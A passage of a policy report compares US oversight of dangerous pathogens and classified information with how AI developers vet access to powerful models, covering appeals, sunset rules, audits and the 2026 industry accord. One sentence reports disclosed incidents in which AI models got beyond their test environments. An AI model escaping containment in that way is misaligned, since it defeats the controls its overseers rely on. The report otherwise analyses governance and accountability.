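7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. Courts offer another route, though a slow one. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the White House's testing framework and reached an agreement in September, but the national cyber director's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The European Commission can fine developers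 within its jurisdiction, but no outside body regularly examines which testers a developer turned away.

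## How access to dangerous pathogens is approved and inspected

A laboratory in the United States needs government approval before it can keep anthrax, plague or several dozen other organisms and toxins that could do severe harm to people, animals or crops. These are legally known as select agents and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003, approves each laboratory and each person who could have access to the material. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. Every year the two agencies publish how many people they refused and how many appealed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released such figures for its own access programmes.

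### Registering a laboratory

Under the federal regulations in the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a university that wants to study the plague bacterium to develop a vaccine can't possess it without a certificate of registration. The university applies to the CDC and lists the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Officials inspect the site before they issue the certificate.

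The certificate covers one location, named agents and specific activities. The university needs approval before researchers use another room or begin a new kind of study. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported approving 960 amendments to registrations in 2024. A few experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug doctors need to control it, require separate permission. By contrast, Anthropic's October rules for security customers extended an approval to future models.

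The university must also name a responsible official with the authority to make its staff follow the rules. The official must be physically on site, arrange yearly internal inspections and report accidents. If the official leaves, work can continue only under a replacement who has passed the government's checks. Inspectors therefore know whom to question, which solves Bovens's problem of many hands on the laboratory's side.

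Registration can take years. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and one of the seven that succeeded dated from 2019. The annual report doesn't explain the delays, and applicants may have caused some of them. But a process that can take about five years would be too slow for an AI model whose successor arrives within months.

### Approving a scientist

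The university then hires a microbiologist for the project. It must decide that she has a legitimate need to handle the bacterium before it sends her details to the government. An FBI unit called the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches for her in criminal, immigration and national security databases. CDC reviews the result and decides whether to approve her.

CDC must refuse approval to certain people, including unlawful drug users and anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, and anyone else if it decides this is necessary to protect public health and safety. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven of them were in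 the country unlawfully and six had serious convictions.

Officials have refused about one applicant for every 230 they approved, so the check probably keeps out few good scientists. But because it is a search of databases, anyone with a clean record can pass it easily. Officials can learn little from it about someone like Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

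For the most dangerous agents, which the regulations call Tier 1 and which include plague, the university must therefore also make its own assessment of the scientist's suitability before she starts, and keep monitoring it afterwards. She and her colleagues must report anything that might affect her ability to work safely. The laboratory also needs at least three security barriers and an alarm system. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. Anthropic, which verifies life scientists before giving them its less restricted model, has published no comparable account of what it checks.

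In 2010, President Obama ordered the creation of Tier 1 so that security would match the risk. His order, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, also recorded concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. The number of registered laboratories has generally fallen since 2015, to 230 at the end of 2024. The decline is consistent with those concerns but doesn't prove them, and the three laboratories that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the material.

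### Records, transfers and inspections

When the scientist takes a vial of plague out of long-term storage, the laboratory records who moved it, when and why. It also logs every entry to the area, with the date, the time and the name of any escort. It keeps these records for three years and has to explain any discrepancy in writing. Anthropic deletes most of its use log after 30 days, so an investigator looking into last year's work would find many more records at the laboratory.

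The inventory tracks containers, so it can miss a theft. Because bacteria multiply, a dishonest scientist could take a trace of a culture, grow more of it elsewhere and leave every vial in its place. For toxins, which don't reproduce, the laboratory has to record how much is left.

If the scientist wants a strain from another American university, both institutions must normally be registered for that agent, and officials must authorise the shipment in advance. The authorisation lapses after 30 days, or immediately if any of the facts it was based on change. Her laboratory must confirm receipt within two business days and alert officials if the package is more than 48 hours late. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024.

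Inspectors can arrive without warning and copy any relevant record. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. In 2025 they issued 164 final reports, 88% of them within the target of 30 business days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026). A laboratory with serious faults can agree to a supervised plan to correct them. Otherwise it has 30 days to fix them, or it may lose its registration. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registration in 2024, but it is unclear from the totals alone whether laboratories behaved well or inspectors were reluctant to punish them.

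Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of an agent. A release means that someone was exposed to the agent at work or that it escaped its primary containment. In 2024 laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. Eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping problems, and none of the releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases. Many of these were probably clinical laboratories, which may not know what a patient's sample contains until they test it.

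The site's registration and the scientist's approval each last at most three years. The laboratory normally goes through a full inspection before renewal, and the scientist needs another records check. A laboratory that leaves the programme has to prove that it destroyed its stock or transferred it to another registered laboratory.

### Checks on the officials who decide

If CDC refuses the scientist access, it must promptly tell her. The statute doesn't expressly require CDC to give reasons, though the regulations list the possible grounds. She has 180 days to appeal in writing to the health secretary, while a university has 30 days to contest a refused registration. The secretary may rely on evidence the scientist can't see if revealing it could compromise national security or a criminal investigation.

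She can then go to court under the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress exempted most export-control decisions. The judge may read the secret evidence and allow the government to give her a summary of any part she needs to respond to. This is a useful model for AI access, where a developer or agency might have a good reason for refusal that it can't fully disclose.

Four people appealed in 2024, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because most grounds for refusal are facts, such as a conviction, that an appeal is unlikely to change. Appeals would matter more for the upper tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, where staff judge whether an applicant is suitable.

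The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, rather than CDC, investigates violations of CDC's rules and can impose fines, which the statute caps at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation. Administrative law judges hear disputes over the fines. This separation protects a laboratory if an inspector is biased against it, and protects the public if an inspector is too friendly with it. But it is mainly a check on access holders. Staff could report officials who ignored a problem through confidential hotlines run by the inspectors general of the two departments. The hotlines have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

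The statute also requires the health secretary to review the list of agents at least every two years. The secretary must consult outside scientists and consider how an agent affects people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines work against it. After a review recorded in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), the government added the SARS virus and two others and dropped several agents, including herpes B virus.

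In changes that took effect in January 2025, the government moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1 and took three species of *Brucella* bacteria off the list, although laboratories had registered these with CDC more often than any other agents. The review is weaker than a sunset clause because an agent stays on the list if officials do nothing. Still, it makes them reconsider restrictions they might otherwise leave in place out of habit. Neither Anthropic's published rules nor Executive Order 14409 requires a similar review.

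Much of the programme is secret. Under freedom of information requests, the agencies can't release documents that identify which laboratory holds which agent. But the statute doesn't protect statistics in this way, and it doesn't allow the agencies to withhold anything from Congress. The public can therefore learn how many people the programme refused, and on what grounds, without potential thieves learning where pathogens are kept.

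### Live anthrax and self-inspection

In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories, at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax by mistake. GAO told Congress that the laboratory had sent the bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories around the world over 12 years. The laboratory's staff had tried to kill the spores with radiation so that others could safely use them in research and to develop detection equipment.

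The controls on transfers didn't stop the shipments because they don't apply to dead organisms. Once Dugway's staff believed that a batch was dead, they didn't need approval to send it, and the recipients didn't need to register. Safety then depended entirely on the radiation killing the spores and on later tests detecting any that survived.

The regulations now require a laboratory to have data showing that its method of killing an agent works, and to send a signed certificate with any material it ships as inactivated. The responsible official must investigate failures and review the methods every year. The Army's investigation produced 35 recommendations. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Defense Department had made progress on them but still needed to improve how it managed the work.

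AI developers rely on a similar exemption when they release a powerful model to the public behind filters. They don't vet ordinary users of Fable because they believe the filters have made it safe enough. If the filters fail, vetting Mythos users carefully helps little. Independent tests of the public version are therefore as important as checks on the people who get the less restricted one.

A second failure concerned the regulators, CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which both run laboratories that handle select agents. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the programme let some agencies oversee their own laboratories, which could create conflicts of interest, and made 11 recommendations to improve oversight. An inspector who closes a colleague's laboratory may embarrass the head of the agency that employs them both. The regulators had tried to reduce this conflict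 by having agriculture inspectors lead visits to CDC's laboratories, but neither agency was independent of the system it oversaw.

The two agencies published a joint strategic plan in November 2018, which CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* lists with the programme's other reviews. In 2024 both regulatory offices were still in the same agencies, and 13% of registered organisations belonged to the federal government.

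In December 2022, Congress took a different approach by requiring the health secretary to notify two committees within 72 hours of learning about a release, loss or theft at a federal laboratory, and to update them within another 14 days. This requirement doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it makes it harder for a department to keep an accident quiet. A similar duty might have helped in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Mythos through a contractor and no rule specified which public body should be told.

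### The last stocks of smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Its member countries have agreed that only two laboratories may keep the live virus: CDC's in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. Research with the virus needs WHO approval, which depends on the advice of an international committee of scientists. WHO teams inspect both sites, normally every two years.

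American law also requires anyone with unescorted access to the virus to have a Top Secret security clearance. The laboratory must have guards on site at all times and four barriers, including a perimeter fence.

In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which member countries vote on WHO policy, recommended destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks on 30 June 1999. It then allowed the laboratories holding them to keep them until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it dropped the fixed date so that research could continue. Later assemblies put off the decision again.

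Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus argue that scientists need it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostics, and that another country or group might have a secret stock. Opponents reply that researchers have already done most of the essential work, and that an accident at either laboratory could restart a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. In 2017, Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by post. If someone could do the same with smallpox, destroying the two stocks would remove less of the danger, but keeping them would also be less necessary, because researchers could recreate the virus if they needed it.

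Several postponements may have been justified, but missing a date had no automatic consequence. The virus stayed in the freezers unless governments agreed to destroy it, and the two countries that held it were among the most reluctant. Under a real sunset clause, those countries would have had to win a vote to keep it. Even then, the WHO could not have forced the United States or Russia to comply. The repeated debates did at least make both countries explain their research to other governments, which meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, but not the part about sanctions.

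The inspections also cover only stocks that governments know about. In July 2014 the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox in the storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on its campus. The system depends on goodwill too. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and a country outside the organisation has less reason to accept its inspectors or its decisions on research.

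### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A developer can give a thousand organisations the same model in an afternoon and still have it, whereas a vial of a pathogen is in only one place at a time. Counting copies therefore helps little when customers use a model through an API. The log of their use matters more, and the developer can cut off an individual user remotely.

A model's weights are more like a pathogen, but an inventory would not reveal their theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Security staff have to watch for unusual data transfers instead. The closest biological parallel is a dishonest scientist who grows a new culture from a trace of an old one.

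Deciding which models belong on a list is also harder. Plague is dangerous whoever holds it, and biologists can usually agree on whether a sample contains it. But testers can disagree about what a model can do, as Irregular and AISI appeared to over GPT-6 Astra. A review every two years would be far too slow for AI models.

The consequences of a wrongful refusal also differ. A university that can't study plague loses a research project, but a hospital that can't use a strong model may be easier to attack, which is a reason to accept more risk when admitting defenders to an AI programme. The pathogen programme's fixed grounds for refusal might also suit security work badly, since a few capable researchers have old hacking convictions.

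The pathogen programme keeps track of nearly 9,000 people, so checks on each person are clearly possible for a group the size of OpenAI's security programme, which in April was expanding to thousands of individuals. Checking everyone Anthropic expects to need advanced security tools would be much harder, so a government check would make most sense for a small upper tier.

### The seven questions for pathogen access

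1. Who decides? CDC or the agriculture department's inspection service does, after the FBI has searched its records. The laboratory decides first whether a scientist needs access. Each registered laboratory has one lead agency, so it knows whom to contact.

2. Are the criteria public? Yes, including the list of agents, the grounds for refusal and the security requirements. The power to refuse anyone for the sake of public health and safety is broad, but an applicant at least knows that it exists.

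3. Is there a decision record? The government keeps a national database of laboratories, agents and approved people, and it publishes the number of refusals with the reasons for them. The rules don't clearly promise each refused person a written explanation.

4. Is there a use log? Laboratories keep detailed records for three years, and inspectors can copy them at any time. The records show who took a vial and the stated purpose, but not everything that person did with it.

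5. Can a refused party appeal? Yes, to the health secretary and then to a court. The refusal of a registration stays in force during the appeal to the secretary.

6. When does access end? Registrations and personal approvals last up to three years, and permission for a transfer lasts 30 days. Officials must regularly review which agents to restrict, though no restriction lapses by itself. The smallpox stocks have outlasted every date set for their destruction.

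7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? Courts can overturn a refusal, Congress can demand the files and change the law, and GAO can expose weaknesses but can't order a remedy. Inspectors general can investigate complaints. The main gap is at the government's own laboratories, where the regulators still belong to departments that they have to inspect.

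## How access to classified information is granted, monitored and withdrawn

Smallpox researchers need a Top Secret clearance, which they get through the system the US government uses to decide who may see its secrets. The public standards for clearances are far more detailed than those Anthropic or OpenAI has set for AI access, and people who are refused a clearance normally get written reasons and a hearing. But a president can bypass these protections, and the administration's lawyers have argued in court that judges can't stop him even if his reason is corrupt.

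President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets three levels of secrecy. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". To see any of it, a person must be eligible (usually called having a clearance), sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know.

### Eligibility and need to know

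A person needs a government agency or contractor to sponsor them for a security clearance. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, relatives, travel, debts and drug use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, investigates most candidates. It searches criminal and financial records, and for Top Secret clearances its investigators also interview people who know the candidate. A trained official called an adjudicator then weighs the evidence and decides whether to grant the clearance.

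Adjudicators across the government have used the same 13 guidelines since 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists warning signs and facts that can outweigh them. For example, unpaid debts count against a candidate because someone could exploit them by offering a bribe, but they count for less if an illness caused them and the candidate is paying them off. Candidates can read the guideline to learn what evidence to gather, such as hospital bills and bank statements.

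The guidelines still leave room for judgement, because an adjudicator has to predict what a candidate might do under pressure. Two careful adjudicators could disagree about someone whose brother lives in Beijing, whereas CDC must refuse a scientist with a serious conviction access to the bacterium that causes plague. If doubt remains, adjudicators must refuse the clearance.

The need-to-know test is narrower than the eligibility test. Whoever holds a piece of classified information decides whether a colleague needs it for a particular government task. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Russian submarines is therefore not entitled to see a file on an informant in Iran. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly apply something like the eligibility test. Once they approve a security firm's staff, the staff can use the model for any permitted job.

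The need-to-know requirement is also easier to neglect. Colleagues often apply it informally, without writing anything down, and an agency that puts thousands of reports on one network may start to assume that anyone with a login needs to read them all.

### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

By the government's count, about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, including more than 1.2 million eligible for Top Secret. In late 2024 a new Top Secret clearance took roughly eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, and a Secret clearance took four to five months. Agencies can grant interim access while an investigation continues. An AI developer could likewise give a hospital under attack access to a weaker model, or access with tighter monitoring, until the developer finished its checks.

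Agencies used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. Someone could run up gambling debts or acquire a criminal record soon after one investigation and not face another for years. The government has replaced these reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check people with clearances against criminal, financial, terrorism and travel records. The Pentagon had enrolled all of its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, by October 2021.

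An alert doesn't end someone's access automatically. Staff first check that it concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. An adjudicator may then ask for an explanation, attach conditions or begin to revoke the clearance. Monitoring addresses one weakness in the AI programmes, where a company may change owners after passing its check. But it only detects what appears in records, so it can miss someone who copies secrets at work but has no debts, arrests or suspicious travel.

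### Reasons, hearings and outside oversight

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, entitles people who are denied a clearance or lose one to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits. They can ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appear in person before an official. A final appeal normally goes to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold one of these steps only by personally certifying that it would reveal classified information and damage national security.

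Contractors' employees have a stronger procedure. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance and his career because of statements by informants he could not question. President Eisenhower then ordered hearings for contractors' staff. An administrative judge at the Pentagon now hears their cases, and an appeal board can review the ruling. The Pentagon publishes the decisions with the names removed, so a lawyer can look up how judges have treated other people with foreign relatives or old debts. OpenAI could likewise publish anonymised refusals without revealing which document an impostor would need to forge.

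These procedures help only people who have a sponsor, because someone an agency decides not to put forward has no refusal to contest.

The Information Security Oversight Office, a small office in the National Archives, checks whether agencies classify information properly. Officials may not classify anything to hide a crime, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The office can inspect agencies, investigate complaints and report to the president. If its director finds that an agency has classified information in violation of the rules, the director can order the agency to declassify it, though the agency can appeal to the president. No auditor has a similar power over the names that the White House keeps secret under its AI framework, or over the framework itself.

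Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, provide another check. An employee who believes that an agency revoked their clearance to punish them for reporting wrongdoing can complain to an inspector general, then seek a further review by a panel of inspectors general from other agencies. Inspectors general have limited independence because the president can dismiss them, as President Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

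For especially sensitive projects, agencies set up special access programmes, which restrict information to a list of approved people. These are the closest parallel to a list of trusted partners. The Defense Department generally has to notify Congress's defence committees and wait 30 days before starting one, and it must report on its programmes every year. The defence secretary can keep some details from the full committees but must give them to each committee's chair and most senior minority member. Executive Order 14409 does not require that Congress be told who becomes a trusted partner.

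### Secrets that expire

Officials who classify a document must set a date or event for its release, usually within ten years and at most 25. A record of permanent historical value is normally declassified on 31 December of the year in which it turns 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. This is the clearest time limit on a restriction in any of the systems compared here. An agency must act to keep a record secret beyond that date, whereas the smallpox stocks remain in storage unless governments decide otherwise.

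| Age of the record | What an agency can keep secret |
|---|---|
| 25 years | Information in nine categories, including codes, current war plans and the design of advanced weapons |
| 50 years | The identities of human sources, key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction, and other information in extraordinary cases |
| 75 years | Only specific information for which the agency wins a further exemption |

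Agencies need approval for these exemptions from a panel of senior officials from several departments. The panel also hears appeals from members of the public when an agency has refused their requests for declassification. It is part of the executive branch, so it is not an outside auditor, but its members have less reason to hide a mistake than the agency that made it.

The 25-year sunset is weaker in practice than it looks. The nine exempt categories cover much of what intelligence agencies do, and nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law with no 25-year limit. Declassified papers may also wait years for archivists to process them. Twenty-five years would be far too long to restrict an AI model, but the same rule could work with a shorter period. For example, Anthropic could lift its restrictions on a Mythos model after nine months unless it persuaded a panel that the model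 still gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

### Jack Teixeira and the warnings nobody passed on

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman with a Top Secret clearance, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His login gave him access to a large collection of intelligence reports that he did not need to read. From 2022 he shared secrets, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

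The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, found that three people in his chain of supervision knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. They had seen him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work and, once, taking notes. Supervisors told him to stop, but some of them deliberately kept the full details from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. According to the inspector general, if any one of them had reported everything, officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months.

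The unit had also made Teixeira's behaviour easier to excuse. It gave its computer staff weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, which made it less clear that they were supposed to maintain the network and not read what was on it. At night a few people worked without a supervisor, and nobody controlled what they printed. The clearance investigation had uncovered violent remarks he made at school, but his commanders never received the results.

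The inspector general held only Teixeira directly responsible for the leak, but the Air Force also disciplined 15 other people and removed the commander of the intelligence wing. People who had failed to act on the warnings therefore faced consequences too, but only after the damage was done. If security officials can't respond in small steps, such as blocking access to one database while they ask questions, a supervisor who fears an overreaction has a reason to stay quiet.

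The most useful evidence was what his colleagues had seen, so more automated vetting might not have helped. AI developers could make the same mistake even with better software. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, warnings go to the customer, whose managers may also prefer to deal with a good engineer informally.

### Why courts defer on clearances

Courts rarely question a decision to take away someone's access, even when it is unfair. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused Thomas Egan a clearance because of his criminal record, and he lost his job at a submarine base. He had been able to respond and offer evidence of his good character. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could review the substance of the refusal when reviewing his dismissal.

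The court ruled that the board could not review the merits of an agency's decision about a clearance. The Constitution gives the president authority over national security secrets, and the court held that nobody has a right to a clearance. A clearance depends on a prediction about how someone will behave, perhaps under blackmail, and the court thought that people without security expertise could not sensibly decide how much risk an agency should accept.

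The argument about expertise is persuasive in a close case, such as the candidate with a brother in Beijing. It is weaker when someone alleges that officials never considered security and acted on, say, a personal grudge, because a judge can recognise a grudge without knowing about espionage. Judges can already read secret evidence when a scientist contests a refusal under the pathogen rules. *Egan* also allowed Congress to provide for court review, so the limit on courts is partly Congress's choice, as it is for export licences.

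Later rulings distinguished between an agency's judgement and how the agency reached it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) in Mark Zaid's case traces this distinction through three decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Greenberg* (1993), the appeals court agreed to hear a claim that questions asked of clearance holders violated their privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. In *Rattigan* (2012), it held that an FBI employee could sue over colleagues who knowingly gave security staff false information, because *Egan* protects only the trained staff who make the decision. But in *Lee* (2024), it refused to hear constitutional claims that challenged the basis for a revocation, because it had no workable standard for deciding whether the agency had judged the risk correctly.

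### Mark Zaid's clearance

Zaid, a lawyer for intelligence officers, soldiers and whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than two decades. He represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment, in 2019. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. The next month Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest". The ACLU of DC's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) notes that the order also named Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden.

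Agencies then told Zaid in writing that they had revoked his clearance. None of them had assessed whether he was a risk, and he did not get the usual chance to respond. He could no longer read a complaint he had helped a client file, and he began turning clients away.

Judge Amir Ali of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Zaid on 23 December 2025. The government relied on *Egan*, but Ali found no security assessment to defer to. Trump's memorandum did not mention national security, and the government had offered no believable reason for the revocation other than that Zaid represented certain clients. Ali therefore held that Zaid was likely to prove that the revocation violated his freedom of speech, his right to a fair procedure and his clients' right to choose their lawyer. He stopped agencies from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid.

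The ruling did not restore anyone else's clearance, although the memorandum had targeted 14 other people, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). The government agreed to obey while it appealed. It also left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

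That possibility exposes a weakness in the distinction between judgement and method. If an agency now reviewed Zaid individually and recorded a security concern, a court might be unable, under *Lee*, to ask whether the concern was sincere. The procedure would still help Zaid, because an official would have to state a reason and he could answer it, but it would not protect him from officials willing to invent one.

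The appeals court heard the case on 14 May 2026, alongside appeals over similar orders against four law firms, all of which had won in the lower courts. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reported that under questioning, the administration's lawyer told the judges that a president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision.

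The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argued in support of Zaid that such revocations would deter lawyers from taking on unpopular clients. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. If the government wins, the guidelines, written reasons and hearings will still apply in ordinary cases, but none will bind a president who wants to punish a particular person. Howard Lutnick kept similar discretion in June over the list of organisations with access to Mythos 5.

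### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

All these rules apply to information that the government has classified. But in the autumn of 2026 it tried to restrict knowledge that private companies had produced with their own models. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (the mathematics of codes) that protects the internet.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Two people told Reuters that Google had paused too, and one of them said that Anthropic had held back its work since October. According to the Reuters story, which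 Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was also considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at any important finding.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded with a joint statement on 5 December that mentioned neither a request nor a pause. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

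The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This seems hard to reconcile with reports that the companies had stopped the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

The government probably had no simple way to classify the research. Executive Order 13526 covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it, which ordinarily excludes a company's own mathematics. Nuclear weapons information and inventions in patent applications are the main exceptions. In 1978 the NSA used the patent rules to impose a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and the government lifted the order after he protested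 publicly. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication.

A request is not subject to these legal limits, but it also lacks the protections that come with classification. For a request, nobody has to state a level of damage, set a release date or answer to the Information Security Oversight Office. If a small team worked under the NSA's direction, the agency might gain enough control over the results to classify them. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared this because they could then lose access to their own discoveries.

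There is a good case for some secrecy. Publishing a method of attack would be dangerous until banks and governments had changed their encryption, and intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work from the companies. Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. VandeHei compared the NSA's hidden scrutiny of models to a secret regulatory regime but thought the response to the encryption problem was smart and proactive.

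These are mainly reasons to guard the findings, and weaker reasons to stop looking for more, because defenders need to know which codes are failing. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the unnamed sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, an open-ended pause could eliminate the lead it was meant to protect.

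### The seven questions for classified information

1. Who decides? An adjudicator decides on eligibility, and whoever holds the information decides who needs to know it. A president can overrule both. In the cryptography case the NSA made the request, but it is unclear who would choose the members of the small team.

2. Are the criteria public? The 13 guidelines are public, and so are the levels of secrecy and the exemptions from declassification. Need to know depends on the task, so candidates can't prepare for it in the same way. The NSA has shown its proposed cryptography rules to AI companies but has not published them.

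3. Is there a decision record? Agencies keep files on eligibility, and the Pentagon publishes anonymised rulings on contractors' staff. There is often no record of why one colleague showed another a document.

4. Is there a use log? Agencies monitor activity on classified networks, though Teixeira's unit did not control printing. Continuous vetting follows people's lives outside work and does not show what they read.

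5. Can a refused party appeal? Normally yes, with written reasons and a chance to appear in person. Courts can examine the procedure but usually not the judgement, and Zaid's appeal may decide whether they can step in when a president skips the procedure altogether.

6. When does access end? A person's access should end when the job no longer requires it, and an agency can suspend it sooner. Most historically valuable records lose their protection after 25 years unless an agency wins an exemption. The reported request to the AI companies has no known end date.

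7. Who outside checks the decider, and with what sanctions? Congress receives notice of special access programmes and can cut off their money. The Information Security Oversight Office can order declassification, but it answers to the president, who can also dismiss inspectors general. Courts are the most independent check, and the administration is asking them to give up their power to review revocations.

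## Who would audit access decisions under the September 2026 accord and the bills in Congress

In September 2026 six AI companies promised to let outside auditors examine their safety controls. By December members of Congress had put forward bills that would require independent audits or government tests. The people behind these plans were mainly worried about dangerous models, but a developer can also give a thoroughly tested model to the wrong organisation, or to a favoured customer before a hospital with a better claim. The auditors would examine such choices only if they, or whoever hires them, interpret a few general phrases in the accord or the bills broadly.

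### What the accord covers

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got beyond test environments.

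Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced much of the accord's text, which describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company has to monitor what its models can do, particularly in hacking and in biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether they are "operating as intended", and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that any problems get fixed.

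The accord set no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could it cover access decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company treats vetting users as part of model safety |
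| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if vetting is one of the controls the auditor examines |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Probably not, since choosing users is mostly a matter of judgement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Probably not, for the same reason |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Yes, if a member asks about them |

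Vetting can reasonably be considered a safety control, because Anthropic and OpenAI relax their filters on hacking only for users they have approved, so a careless approval weakens their protection against misuse. An auditor who took this view could check whether every account with access to Mythos belonged to an approved organisation, and whether that organisation had submitted the required evidence. These checks would be useful, especially after outsiders reached Mythos through a contractor.

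An audit might not reveal favouritism, because the auditor checks whether a control works as the company intends, and a company may intend to favour its biggest customers. If its staff then reject a network of twelve hospitals for spending too little, the control has worked. To criticise that decision, the auditor would need a standard that the company's sales department couldn't change.

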